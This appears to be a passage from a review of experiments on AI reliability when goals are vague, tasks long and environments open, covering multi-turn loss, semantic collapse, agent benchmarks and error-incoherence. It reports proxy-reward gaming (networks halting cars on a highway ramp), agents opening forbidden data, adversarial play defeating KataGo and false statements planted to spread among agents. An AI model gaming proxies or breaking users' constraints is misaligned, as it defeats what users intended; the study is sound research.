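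Rewards can be incomplete too. Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not establish how often training exploits a faulty proxy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and an Atari game. To study the effect of greater capability, they mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Five of the nine proxies led to policies with a low true reward. In four of those five cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

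One of the abrupt changes happened in a task where cars merge onto a highway. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. For example, if ten cars pass at 100 km/h while one stands still, the average speed is 91 km/h, compared with 80 km/h if all eleven slow to that speed for the merge. The larger networks therefore scored better on the proxy, although the cars they stopped never got onto the highway.

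Studying only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this. The proxy made it hard to predict one network's behaviour from another's, although nothing suggests that the larger network behaved erratically. Pan and colleagues chose the nine proxies, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Some of their proxies were harmless. Agents rewarded for surviving long and shooting little in the Atari game also scored higher in the game as they grew more skilful, except for a few that exploited a bug.

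### The same task at once or in pieces

People often tell a language model roughly what they want and fill in the details later. Laban et al. (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared this with giving the whole task at the start. They split each of 600 benchmark instructions into pieces that together contained the same information.

One of the instructions is a problem about a boy, Jay, who wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first piece of the instruction asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight. Later pieces give the rate, the target and the melting. Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour, so the right answer is five hours. A model that answers before it receives the information about melting will get three hours.

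A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the model under test gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. This rule helps the model by allowing it several attempts. The tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. The experiment ran each of fifteen models ten times per instruction in each setting, producing over 200,000 simulated conversations.

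Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. The introduction to the paper gives average scores of 90% for whole instructions and 65% for instructions in pieces, a fall of 25 points. The detailed results show a similar fall of 27 points, but from a lower average, about 67 to 40, because captions and summaries get low marks even with full instructions. To get the paper's figure of 39%, Laban and Hayashi calculated the share of its original score that each model lost on each task and averaged those shares, so a fall from 20 to 12 counts as much as one from 90 to 54. The diagram at the front of the paper gives 35%, and its caption doesn't explain how that was calculated, but the detailed results support 39%.

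A model's average score can fall because its best runs get worse or because its runs become less consistent. Laban and Hayashi used the ten scores for each instruction to measure these two effects separately. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly what the model achieves on a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is the gap between good and bad runs. A model that scores 60 every time has an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. One that scores 100 on six runs and 0 on four has the same average, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

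When instructions came in pieces, the models' aptitude fell by 16% on average and their unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical instruction, the best and worst runs were about 50 points apart. The main effect was therefore that results varied much more from run to run, though the models could often still do the task.

Several controls narrow down the cause. In one, the model received all the pieces as a list in a single message. Scores were 95.1% of those for the original instructions, so cutting up the text had not lost or garbled much information. Laban and Hayashi also tried two controls that repeated information during the conversation, with two models on four of the tasks.

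| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs, yet only about half of the loss disappears. Forgetting alone therefore can't explain the loss, and something in the earlier conversation still lowers performance. Laban and Hayashi found that models often proposed a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on that answer when new information arrived.

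Randomness in word choice was not the main cause either. A language model's temperature setting controls this randomness. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received the whole instruction at once, but stayed at about 30 when the instruction came in pieces, even with the simulated user also at the lowest temperature. A one-word difference early in a conversation can change how the rest of it goes.

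Giving a task in pieces makes the goal vaguer at the start and also adds turns, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. In a small translation test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a document two sentences at a time. Each batch was a complete task that later batches did not alter, so the test added turns without making the goal vaguer. The models translated about as well as when they received the whole document at once. This is only one task and two models, but it suggests that missing information matters more than the length of the conversation.

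The simulated users were also more orderly than real ones and always supplied all the information eventually. A retest in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) found losses of a similar size. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed only about 60% as well when the information was spread over several messages as when it came in one.

However, *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that teaches a model to wait until it has enough information and then answer as it would if it had received the whole task at once. The method raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, from 44.7% to 71.7% on tasks given in pieces. Training can therefore remove at least part of the large loss of stability that Laban and Hayashi measured.

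### Requirements left out of a prompt

In the snowball problem, the model eventually receives the missing facts, but developers who build a product on a language model often leave requirements out of the model's instructions permanently because they never thought of them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to those requirements.

The experiment used 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Travel advice, for example, might have to include a weather warning or a reminder about visas. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements for its task, and these were rotated so that every requirement was stated equally often. Automatic checks, which agreed with human judgement 95.6% of the time, counted how many answers met each requirement.

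Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models still met the omitted requirement in at least 98% of their answers. This share was highest, at 70.7%, for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as the weather warning. A vague prompt does little harm when the model's usual behaviour already matches what the developer wanted.

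That usual behaviour is less stable than behaviour the prompt asks for. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements the prompt contained, success on an omitted requirement varied more than twice as much as on a stated one. They also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. Most updates had little effect or helped, but 5.9% of omitted requirements became more than 20% less likely to be met, almost double the rate for stated ones. GPT-4o's answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim between the May and August 2024 versions, a change that a developer who had never asked for skimmable answers would have had no reason to test for.

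Stating more requirements makes a goal less vague, but models then meet each one less reliably on average. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. At 85%, an average answer misses nearly three of the 19. Some requirements conflicted with one another, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples.

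Yang and colleagues then used a search program to choose which requirements to state, judging each prompt by how well the answers met all 20. The resulting prompts were over 40% shorter and performed 3.8% better on average than prompts that stated 19. It helped to leave out requirements the model met by default and use the space for those it didn't. So stating the goal more fully does not always improve behaviour, at least for these models from 2024. Newer models may handle longer lists.

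### Scattered answers and consistent mistakes

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, used short programming tasks to test whether a model gives different answers when it repeatedly receives the same request and that request allows several readings. Some methods for detecting vague requests assume that it does.

One of their examples asks for a function that returns the maximum value in a list of mixed types. For the list 3, 7.5, "pear", 5, the maximum could be 7.5 (the largest number), 5 (the largest whole number) or "pear" (if the function compares words alphabetically). On every attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a function that returned the largest number. The hidden tests show that the task's author wanted the largest whole number, so all the attempts were wrong in the same way. The task comes from the ordinary version of MBPP, a widely used set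 of beginner-level Python problems, and nobody had made it vague on purpose.

Richter and Papadakis used versions of three sets of programming problems in which other researchers had made the descriptions ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They asked three models for up to 25 programs per task and ran the programs on the same inputs. They counted two programs as the same interpretation if their outputs matched on every input. This method can distinguish two readings only if the inputs include some on which the readings differ. For example, a list without decimals would not separate the two numerical readings above. Semantic collapse means that all the programs for a task share one interpretation although the request allows several.

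The paper measures inconsistency as the chance that two random programs for the same task will behave differently on a random input. In its chart for Claude Sonnet 4.5, vaguer descriptions raised this chance by a factor of 2.79 on average, as commonly expected. But inconsistency varied between tasks. On the vague versions of MBPP, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness.

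Models settled on a single wrong interpretation for 10% to 11% of tasks with the original MBPP descriptions, and for 23% to 55% with the vague ones. The effect was smaller on HumanEval, another set of short problems, and almost absent on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems. Descriptions in both of those sets include sample inputs and outputs, which supply some of what the text leaves out. An interpretation counts as wrong if it differs from what the original author intended. If a description contradicts itself, a good programmer who could not ask for clarification might choose the same interpretation as the model.

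A vague goal can therefore make a system's behaviour vary among several interpretations of the goal, or make the system consistently follow one wrong interpretation. Repeated sampling detects only the variation. The older experiments show both patterns. The 50 image classifiers disagreed with one another on unfamiliar pictures, while the CoinRun agents all ran to the right.

Scatter and collapse have very different effects on forecasting. Someone who took ten matching programs as proof of success would forecast a success probability of 1 for the maximum-value task and incur a Brier loss of 1, the highest possible, while someone who knew from earlier tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 returns the largest number would forecast 0 and be right every time. Semantic collapse makes a system stable and, to an informed observer, predictable, but it misleads people who can check the answer only by asking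 again.

Taking more samples helps to some extent. If an alternative reading appears with probability ε in each sample, the chance of missing it in k samples is (1 − ε)^k. When ε is 5%, ten samples miss the reading about 60% of the time. About 300 samples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing a reading that has at least a 1% chance of appearing in each sample. Richter and Papadakis priced that many at over $391 for one pass through MBPP with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sampling cannot reveal a reading that the model never produces. Raising the temperature modestly reduced GPT-4.1-mini's consistent mistakes on the original MBPP tasks, from 15.1% to 10.3%.

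Collapse onto one reading also occurs outside programming. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) examined methods that estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer. Ambiguous questions received lower uncertainty scores than questions the model simply got wrong, because the model could pick one reading and stick to it. Asking the model to state its uncertainty in words worked better for some models, so the ambiguity may be detectable even when the answers all agree.

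### Agents that lack a goal, a fact or a rule

Many language models now work as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, and an instruction to an agent can be incomplete in more ways than a question can. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (such as which data the agent must not open) were ambiguous or missing. Five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each worked with four harnesses, the software that manages an agent's tools and memory. There were three runs for each combination of task version, model and harness, or 20,160 in total.

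| What was unclear or missing | Main effect compared with the complete version |
|---|---|
| Goal | Completion fell by 57.2 percentage points |
| Context | Agents used about 66,600 more tokens (units of text) per run |
| Constraints | Completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 |

The result for constraints is the most troubling of the three because the finished work looks normal. In one task, the complete version forbids the agent to open certain profile data, and the incomplete version omits that rule. An agent that opens the data and delivers the right schedule has completed the task but broken a rule it never saw. Huang and colleagues judged every version by the complete set of rules, so the fall of 73 points measures how far the agents departed from what the user intended, not their willingness to disobey.

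Some of the 57.2-point fall when goals were missing reflects sensible behaviour. When an agent stopped to ask for the goal, nobody answered, and the run usually counted as incomplete.

Missing information did more harm than ambiguous information for all three types. The ranking of model and harness combinations also changed with the version of the task, and the best combination with complete instructions was not always the best with incomplete ones. Combinations that succeeded more often were not always more consistent across their three runs. A developer therefore can't rely on tests with complete instructions to show how an agent will handle vague ones.

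### Clarifying questions

Vague requests are common in software work. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) analysed 163 real reports of software problems and found that, on average, a report left out 4.53 requirements that a programmer would need to write the code.

Current models sometimes ask for clarification when a question is incomplete. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on factual questions, which they received first in full and then without the words that identify the subject. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the other two thirds, and slightly more than half of those answers were wrong. Removing the words lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 59.9% to 31.8%, but the share answered incorrectly fell only from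 38.5% to 34.5%.

Developers can train models to ask more clarifying questions. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100% on this measure, but it would annoy users with unnecessary questions. A better test also includes complete instructions and measures how often the agent correctly decides whether to ask. The agent scored 83.95% on this test. Other methods that asked about equally often differed considerably in how well they judged when to ask.

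Clarifying questions help only if they address the information that is missing from the task description. Richter and Papadakis simulated a method that samples several programs and asks a question when they behave differently. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one round of questioning and to 51.3% after about four. With the original descriptions, it had solved about 76% of the tasks. On 23% of the ambiguous tasks, all the sampled programs implemented the same wrong interpretation from the start, so the method never asked a question.

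By the end of these conversations, the programs agreed on every ambiguous task, but on 48.7% of tasks they agreed on something wrong. The questions had removed the inconsistency but left most of the errors, which can happen because the method builds its questions from differences between the programs. If two programs are based on the same basic misunderstanding and differ only in how they treat an empty list, the method will generate questions only about the empty list.

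Missing constraints are hard to recover for a similar reason. An agent with no sign that a rule exists is unlikely to ask about it. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answering their agents' questions would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. This probably overstates the benefit, since it assumes that a single question recovers all the missing information. Even so, the estimated gains came mainly from reducing unfinished work, and most of the constraint violations remained.

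In experiments on software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions could waste the user's time without improving the result, because irrelevant answers cancelled out the benefit of useful ones.

Even after a thorough conversation with the client, the strongest recent models often build software that fails some tests. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real commissions from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Nine models questioned a simulated client for as long as they wanted, then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every test on 67 tasks, while the weakest model did so on 39.

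Li and colleagues also tested each model's understanding of what the client wanted, using a separate run so that the test could not give the model hints while it built the program. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%. Across the nine models, those that understood the client better also tended to deliver more working programs, with a correlation of 0.89. This does not prove that better questions led to better programs, since a stronger model is likely to be better at both. The result is also consistent with two kinds of failure, in which a model misunderstands what the client wants or understands it but fails to build it.

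## Experiments that vary the length of the task and the openness of the environment

A system may carry out the same task differently each time, even when the task is fully described. A long task offers more chances to go wrong, and an open environment presents situations that training did not cover. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair mistakes will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so researchers can't rely on this calculation to determine how reliability changes with length. Instead, they give the same system the same task many times.

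### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether language models tend to fail consistently or inconsistently. A model that always makes the same mistake may be pursuing the wrong goal, whereas the failures of a model that errs differently each time are more like industrial accidents. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

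error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

For example, an answer to a question with four options can be written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If the right answer is A, the error is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and the numbers for A.

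| Behaviour over many runs | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Any option, at random | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A in 90% of runs, B in 10% | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The random guesser's average answer differs from the right answer by 0.75 on option A and by 0.25 on each of the others, so bias² is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Each guess is as far from the average as the right answer is, so the variance is also 0.75. The model that is nearly always right has the highest error-incoherence in the table because its few mistakes differ from its usual answer.

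For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of this measure based on the logarithms of probabilities. They report similar trends with squared error. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of them models from 2025 or earlier, on four kinds of task:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge);
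- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the repair;
- questions about safety, such as how the model feels about being disconnected;
- a synthetic task in which small networks imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a function.

The language models answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, they answered three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before the question, so the variance includes some sensitivity to the input as well as differences between identical runs. A check with 100 answers per question showed that the overall estimates settle after about 30 answers, although estimates for a single question may not.

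### The effects of length and size

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by a model's average reasoning length and divided them into equal-sized groups. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on the multiple-choice and safety questions, and with the number of actions on SWE-bench. In one example, which they chose because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between opposite answers to a question about disconnection in almost every run.

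Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence also fell on the easy questions, but it stayed level or rose on the hardest. As the models grew, bias fell at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Hägele and colleagues call the rise on the hardest questions noisy, and Llama 3 did not show it on MMLU. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

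The synthetic task, minimising a function of four variables that was steep in some directions and shallow in others, gave a clearer result. Networks of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to predict each step of an optimiser from some 20,000 example paths. They then produced 2,048 steps on their own from each of 4,096 starting points. Error-incoherence rose along the path. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

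Variance has a different meaning in this experiment, however, because it came from differences between starting points. The networks always chose the most likely next digit, so the same starting point led to the same path every time, and someone with a copy of a network could have predicted all of its paths by running it.

Hägele and colleagues also cite a small survey. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how coherent their behaviour seemed. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. The opinions of eleven people are weak evidence about how AI systems behave.

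### Objections to the measure

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can be high even when the total error is tiny. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias² of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, although it rarely errs. In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues explain that they wanted to know what a model's errors look like, separately from how many there are, which a ratio makes possible.

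That is a fair answer to their question, but the amount of variance matters more for forecasting than its share of the error. If a model chooses between two answers and is right with probability p, its variance by the squared measure is 2p(1 − p), twice the lowest Brier loss that a forecaster who knows p can achieve. Since bias and variance both tend to fall as models grow, a larger model can be more error-incoherent than a smaller one and still be easier to predict.

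Harder questions also take longer, so difficulty could explain the rise that Hägele and colleagues found. To check this, they split the runs on each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer runs. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split runs by the number of actions. More frequent mistakes also don't necessarily raise error-incoherence. In the example with answers A and B, it falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 40%.

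Even among runs on the same question, longer runs may give more varied answers because a long argument can support any of the options, while a short one may support only one or two. If so, this would happen with any model, and the result would mostly reflect the questions rather than the models. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism, so their result is best read as a correlation.

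One experiment in the same paper suggests that length itself does not cause the higher error-incoherence. Raising the models' reasoning budgets, which makes them reason for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that a run is already in difficulty.

The results on model size depend more on the choice of measure. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) re-examined the logarithmic version on runs in which a model names one option instead of giving probabilities. If the right answer is also the most common one, bias is almost zero under this version and the whole error counts as variance. Error-incoherence on that question is then about 1, whether the model gives a different answer in 1% of runs or in 40%. As models improve, the right answer becomes the most common one on more questions, which can raise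 error-incoherence. In the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the largest model had a higher error-incoherence than the smallest, but four alternative measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family tested.

This criticism applies less to the finding about length, because that finding also appears with squared error and in the coding tasks. On model size, the blog post by Hägele and colleagues now describes the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence as inconsistent.

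None of these experiments tests vague goals. Measuring bias requires a right answer to compare against, so the tasks needed answer keys, unit tests or a known minimum. For open-ended versions of the safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied in meaning. This variation mostly increased with longer reasoning.

If the training objective differs from what the designers intended, the researchers expect bias to dominate as models become more capable, because other sources of error shrink while that difference remains. In semantic collapse, a model keeps choosing the same wrong reading of a vague request, so its error-incoherence would be 0.

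### Averaging several answers

A system can reduce variance by answering several times and averaging the results. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of E answers, for E up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as statistical theory predicts for independent answers, and bias stayed the same.

For the random guesser in the four-option example, averaging E guesses gives an error of 0.75 + 0.75/E. Going from a single guess to an average of ten reduces the error from 1.5 to 0.825 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.09. The averaged answer is stable because it gives each option close to a quarter of the probability every time, but it doesn't help identify the right option.

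Agents have a further problem with averaging, because their actions change the environment. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually can't return to the starting point and try nine more times before choosing an action. Hägele and colleagues note that random errors tend to accumulate over a sequence of actions unless something corrects them.

### Success in every run

Many tests of agents report only the share of tasks that an agent completes, usually from one run of each task. This hides the important difference between an agent that has an 80% chance of success on every task, independently in each run, and one that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

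| Measure | 80% chance on every task | The same fifth always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Success in at least one of eight runs | almost 100% | 80% |
| Success in all eight runs | 17% | 80% |

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k runs pass@k, and the chance of success in all k runs pass^k. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has a higher pass@8 than an agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, but a much lower pass^8 (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, compared with 0.8). The second agent is also easier to work with if its user can tell which tasks it will fail, as with a car that fails only on winding roads.

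*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, applies twelve measures of reliability to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The measures fall into four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
- Robustness is the share of an agent's normal success rate that survives tool failures, changes of data format or a rewording of the instructions.
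- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks set rules and how serious the violations are.

The outcome measure averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if its runs on each task all succeed or all fail, and 0.36 if 80% of them succeed on every task. Because an agent that fails every task also scores 1, the measure should be read alongside the success rate. The study used five runs per task. With so few runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average rather than 0, because four or five of its runs would often have the same outcome by chance.

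Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained errors. Such errors especially distort measures of predictability, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer seems overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

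Over two years of new models, accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability, which combines the first three groups, improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured setting makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways. The comparison is only weak evidence that open environments make systems less stable, because the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the software around the model.

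Agents often failed on tasks that they had completed in another run. Setting the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it did not prevent this, because small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can change the output. The agents generally chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. On harder GAIA tasks, the amount of computing and the number of actions became less predictable for most models, but the consistency of outcomes rose for some models and fell for others.

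The robustness tests come closer to an experiment on the environment, because Rabanser and colleagues changed the conditions and kept the tasks the same. They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and in separate runs they renamed fields and changed date formats. Most models handled both almost perfectly. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced many models' performance more than these modest changes to the environment did. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice.

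Newer models are better calibrated on average. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 70% of the tasks for which it states 70% confidence. But an agent that states 70% for every task can be perfectly calibrated even though its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail. Newer models were generally better at distinguishing likely successes from likely failures on τ-bench, but on GAIA this ability did not improve noticeably, and it worsened in some of the most recent models. Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

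### Messy tasks

Long tasks tend to differ from short ones in more than length. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has tried to separate the two. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and modelled its chance of success as

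P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. β sets how steeply success falls with length, and the function σ converts the result into a probability. An agent's horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than for 50%.

Kwa and colleagues then rated the tasks from their two sets of longer problems on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a novel situation, a limited resource, a changing environment and real-time coordination. Each task got one point for each kind present. Among tasks of the same length, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point.

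The tasks averaged 3.2 points for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If the success rate kept falling at the same slope, it would be 47 percentage points lower at 9 points than at 3.2, but no task in the set was messy enough to test this.

Agents improved as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half of the tasks. Messiness still lowered the success rate at any given time. The models in this analysis are now old, so the 8-point penalty for messiness may not apply to current ones.

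The messiness score combines vague goals, difficult environments and interaction, which the claim under test treats separately. Kwa and colleagues describe messy work as work with unclear success criteria, poor feedback or several streams to coordinate. The study also compared tasks that already differed in messiness instead of making tidy tasks messier, so some other feature of the messy tasks may explain part of the penalty. Some tasks involved timing, but none required working or competing with people or other agents.

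Records of the runs suggest that feedback is important. Agents did badly when they had no easy way to check their work, for instance when they had to identify a hidden function but could not test it freely. They also tended to guess before looking for information. In one task, a file on the same computer explained how to communicate with a piece of software, but agents opened it only after they had guessed and got an error. An environment that doesn't change can therefore still be difficult if it reveals little about the effects of an action.

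In more recent notes, METR stresses how uncertain its measurements are. In January, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the same note, METR lists poorly defined goals, messiness and the need for background knowledge among the ways real work differs from the tests. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

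In a further note in March, METR (2026) identified the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty. Only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the result depends heavily on whether the tasks of a certain length happen to be messy.

Rare failures are even harder to measure. According to METR's January note, estimating the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time would require about 300 very different tasks at each length and almost no scoring errors. A smaller set could easily miss the kind of task on which the agent fails in practice.

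### Defeats in a closed game

Machine-learning systems can fail unexpectedly even when the goal is exact and the environment is closed, as in Go. In 2023 Wang and colleagues reported that KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs and better than any human player, regularly lost to the unusual play of a program trained specifically to find its weaknesses.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions based on this play to its training, at first in 0.08% of its practice games and later in a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new adversaries still beat the retrained versions. One won 91% of its games against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, using a kind of play that the defence had not covered. It did less well when KataGo searched further ahead. A human expert could reproduce the attacks.

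KataGo had the same goal and rules in these games as in those it won, but it had to play different positions. Go allows so many positions that training covers only a tiny part of them, and an opponent who looks for weaknesses can steer the game into positions that training didn't cover. A single opponent can therefore cause a distribution shift inside a closed environment.

The defeats were also easy to forecast for anyone who knew about the adversary. Someone who predicted a KataGo win every time, based on its record against ordinary players, would have had a Brier loss of 0.91 in those games. A forecaster who had seen the adversary play and gave KataGo a 9% chance of winning would have had a Brier loss of about 0.08.

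## Experiments with several agents and several people

KataGo lost to an opponent trained to beat it. Most learned systems instead deal with customers, colleagues and other programs that are not adversarial, but these interactions can still cause problems. One agent may pass an error on to the next, several people may give an agent conflicting instructions, or agents may adapt to one another until the group does something that was not the goal of any member. Other people and agents can also catch mistakes, so adding one may help or harm.

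A good experiment would add an agent or a person and change nothing else. This is hard to arrange because adding a participant usually also means more messages, a longer run and less information for each participant.

### Sharing control with a customer

A customer whose mobile data has stopped working may need the phone company to enable roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) contains 114 repair tasks of this kind. The company's agent could change the customer's account, while a second language model played the customer and operated a simulated phone. For comparison, the agent also worked on the same faults alone, using a written ticket and controlling both the account and the phone.

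When working with a customer, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in a single run and o4-mini solved 42%. These rates were 18 and 25 percentage points lower than when the models worked alone.

Sharing control may not explain the whole difference. The agent that worked alone also had a more specific goal, because the ticket described how to tell whether it had succeeded. The simulated customer also made mistakes, which made success impossible in 6% of the 50 conversations that Barres and colleagues checked by hand. These mistakes could account for up to a third of GPT-4.1's drop in performance.

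In a third condition, the agent received the full list of correct actions but still had to get the customer to carry out some of them. Both models did better than in the ordinary shared condition, and o4-mini improved more than GPT-4.1. Working out the repair was therefore part of the difficulty, along with guiding the customer through it.

Agents also tended to do better when the simulated customer was a patient office worker than when it was an anxious retired librarian who knew little about phones. When the customer had no description, agents did no better than with the librarian, and sometimes did worse.

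The evidence on consistency is weaker. Barres and colleagues ran every task four times, but they compared agents with and without a customer only by their success in a single run. They broke down their results for repeated runs by type of customer service, phone fault and customer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about as often in a single run on phone repairs as on airline bookings, where the customer can talk but has no tools. However, its chance of succeeding in every run fell faster on phone repairs as the number of runs increased. Shared control may be the reason, but the two services also differ in their rules, tools and tasks.

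### Errors that spread through a group

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a false statement in one agent's instructions and measured what share of the group adopted it. In a chain, where each agent hands its work to the next, the error advanced one agent at a time. An agent that hears the error from several others is more likely to adopt it. Suppose each agent that repeats the error has an independent 30% chance of persuading the recipient. With three such agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

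Planting an error shows how it spreads, but not how often groups go wrong in ordinary work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
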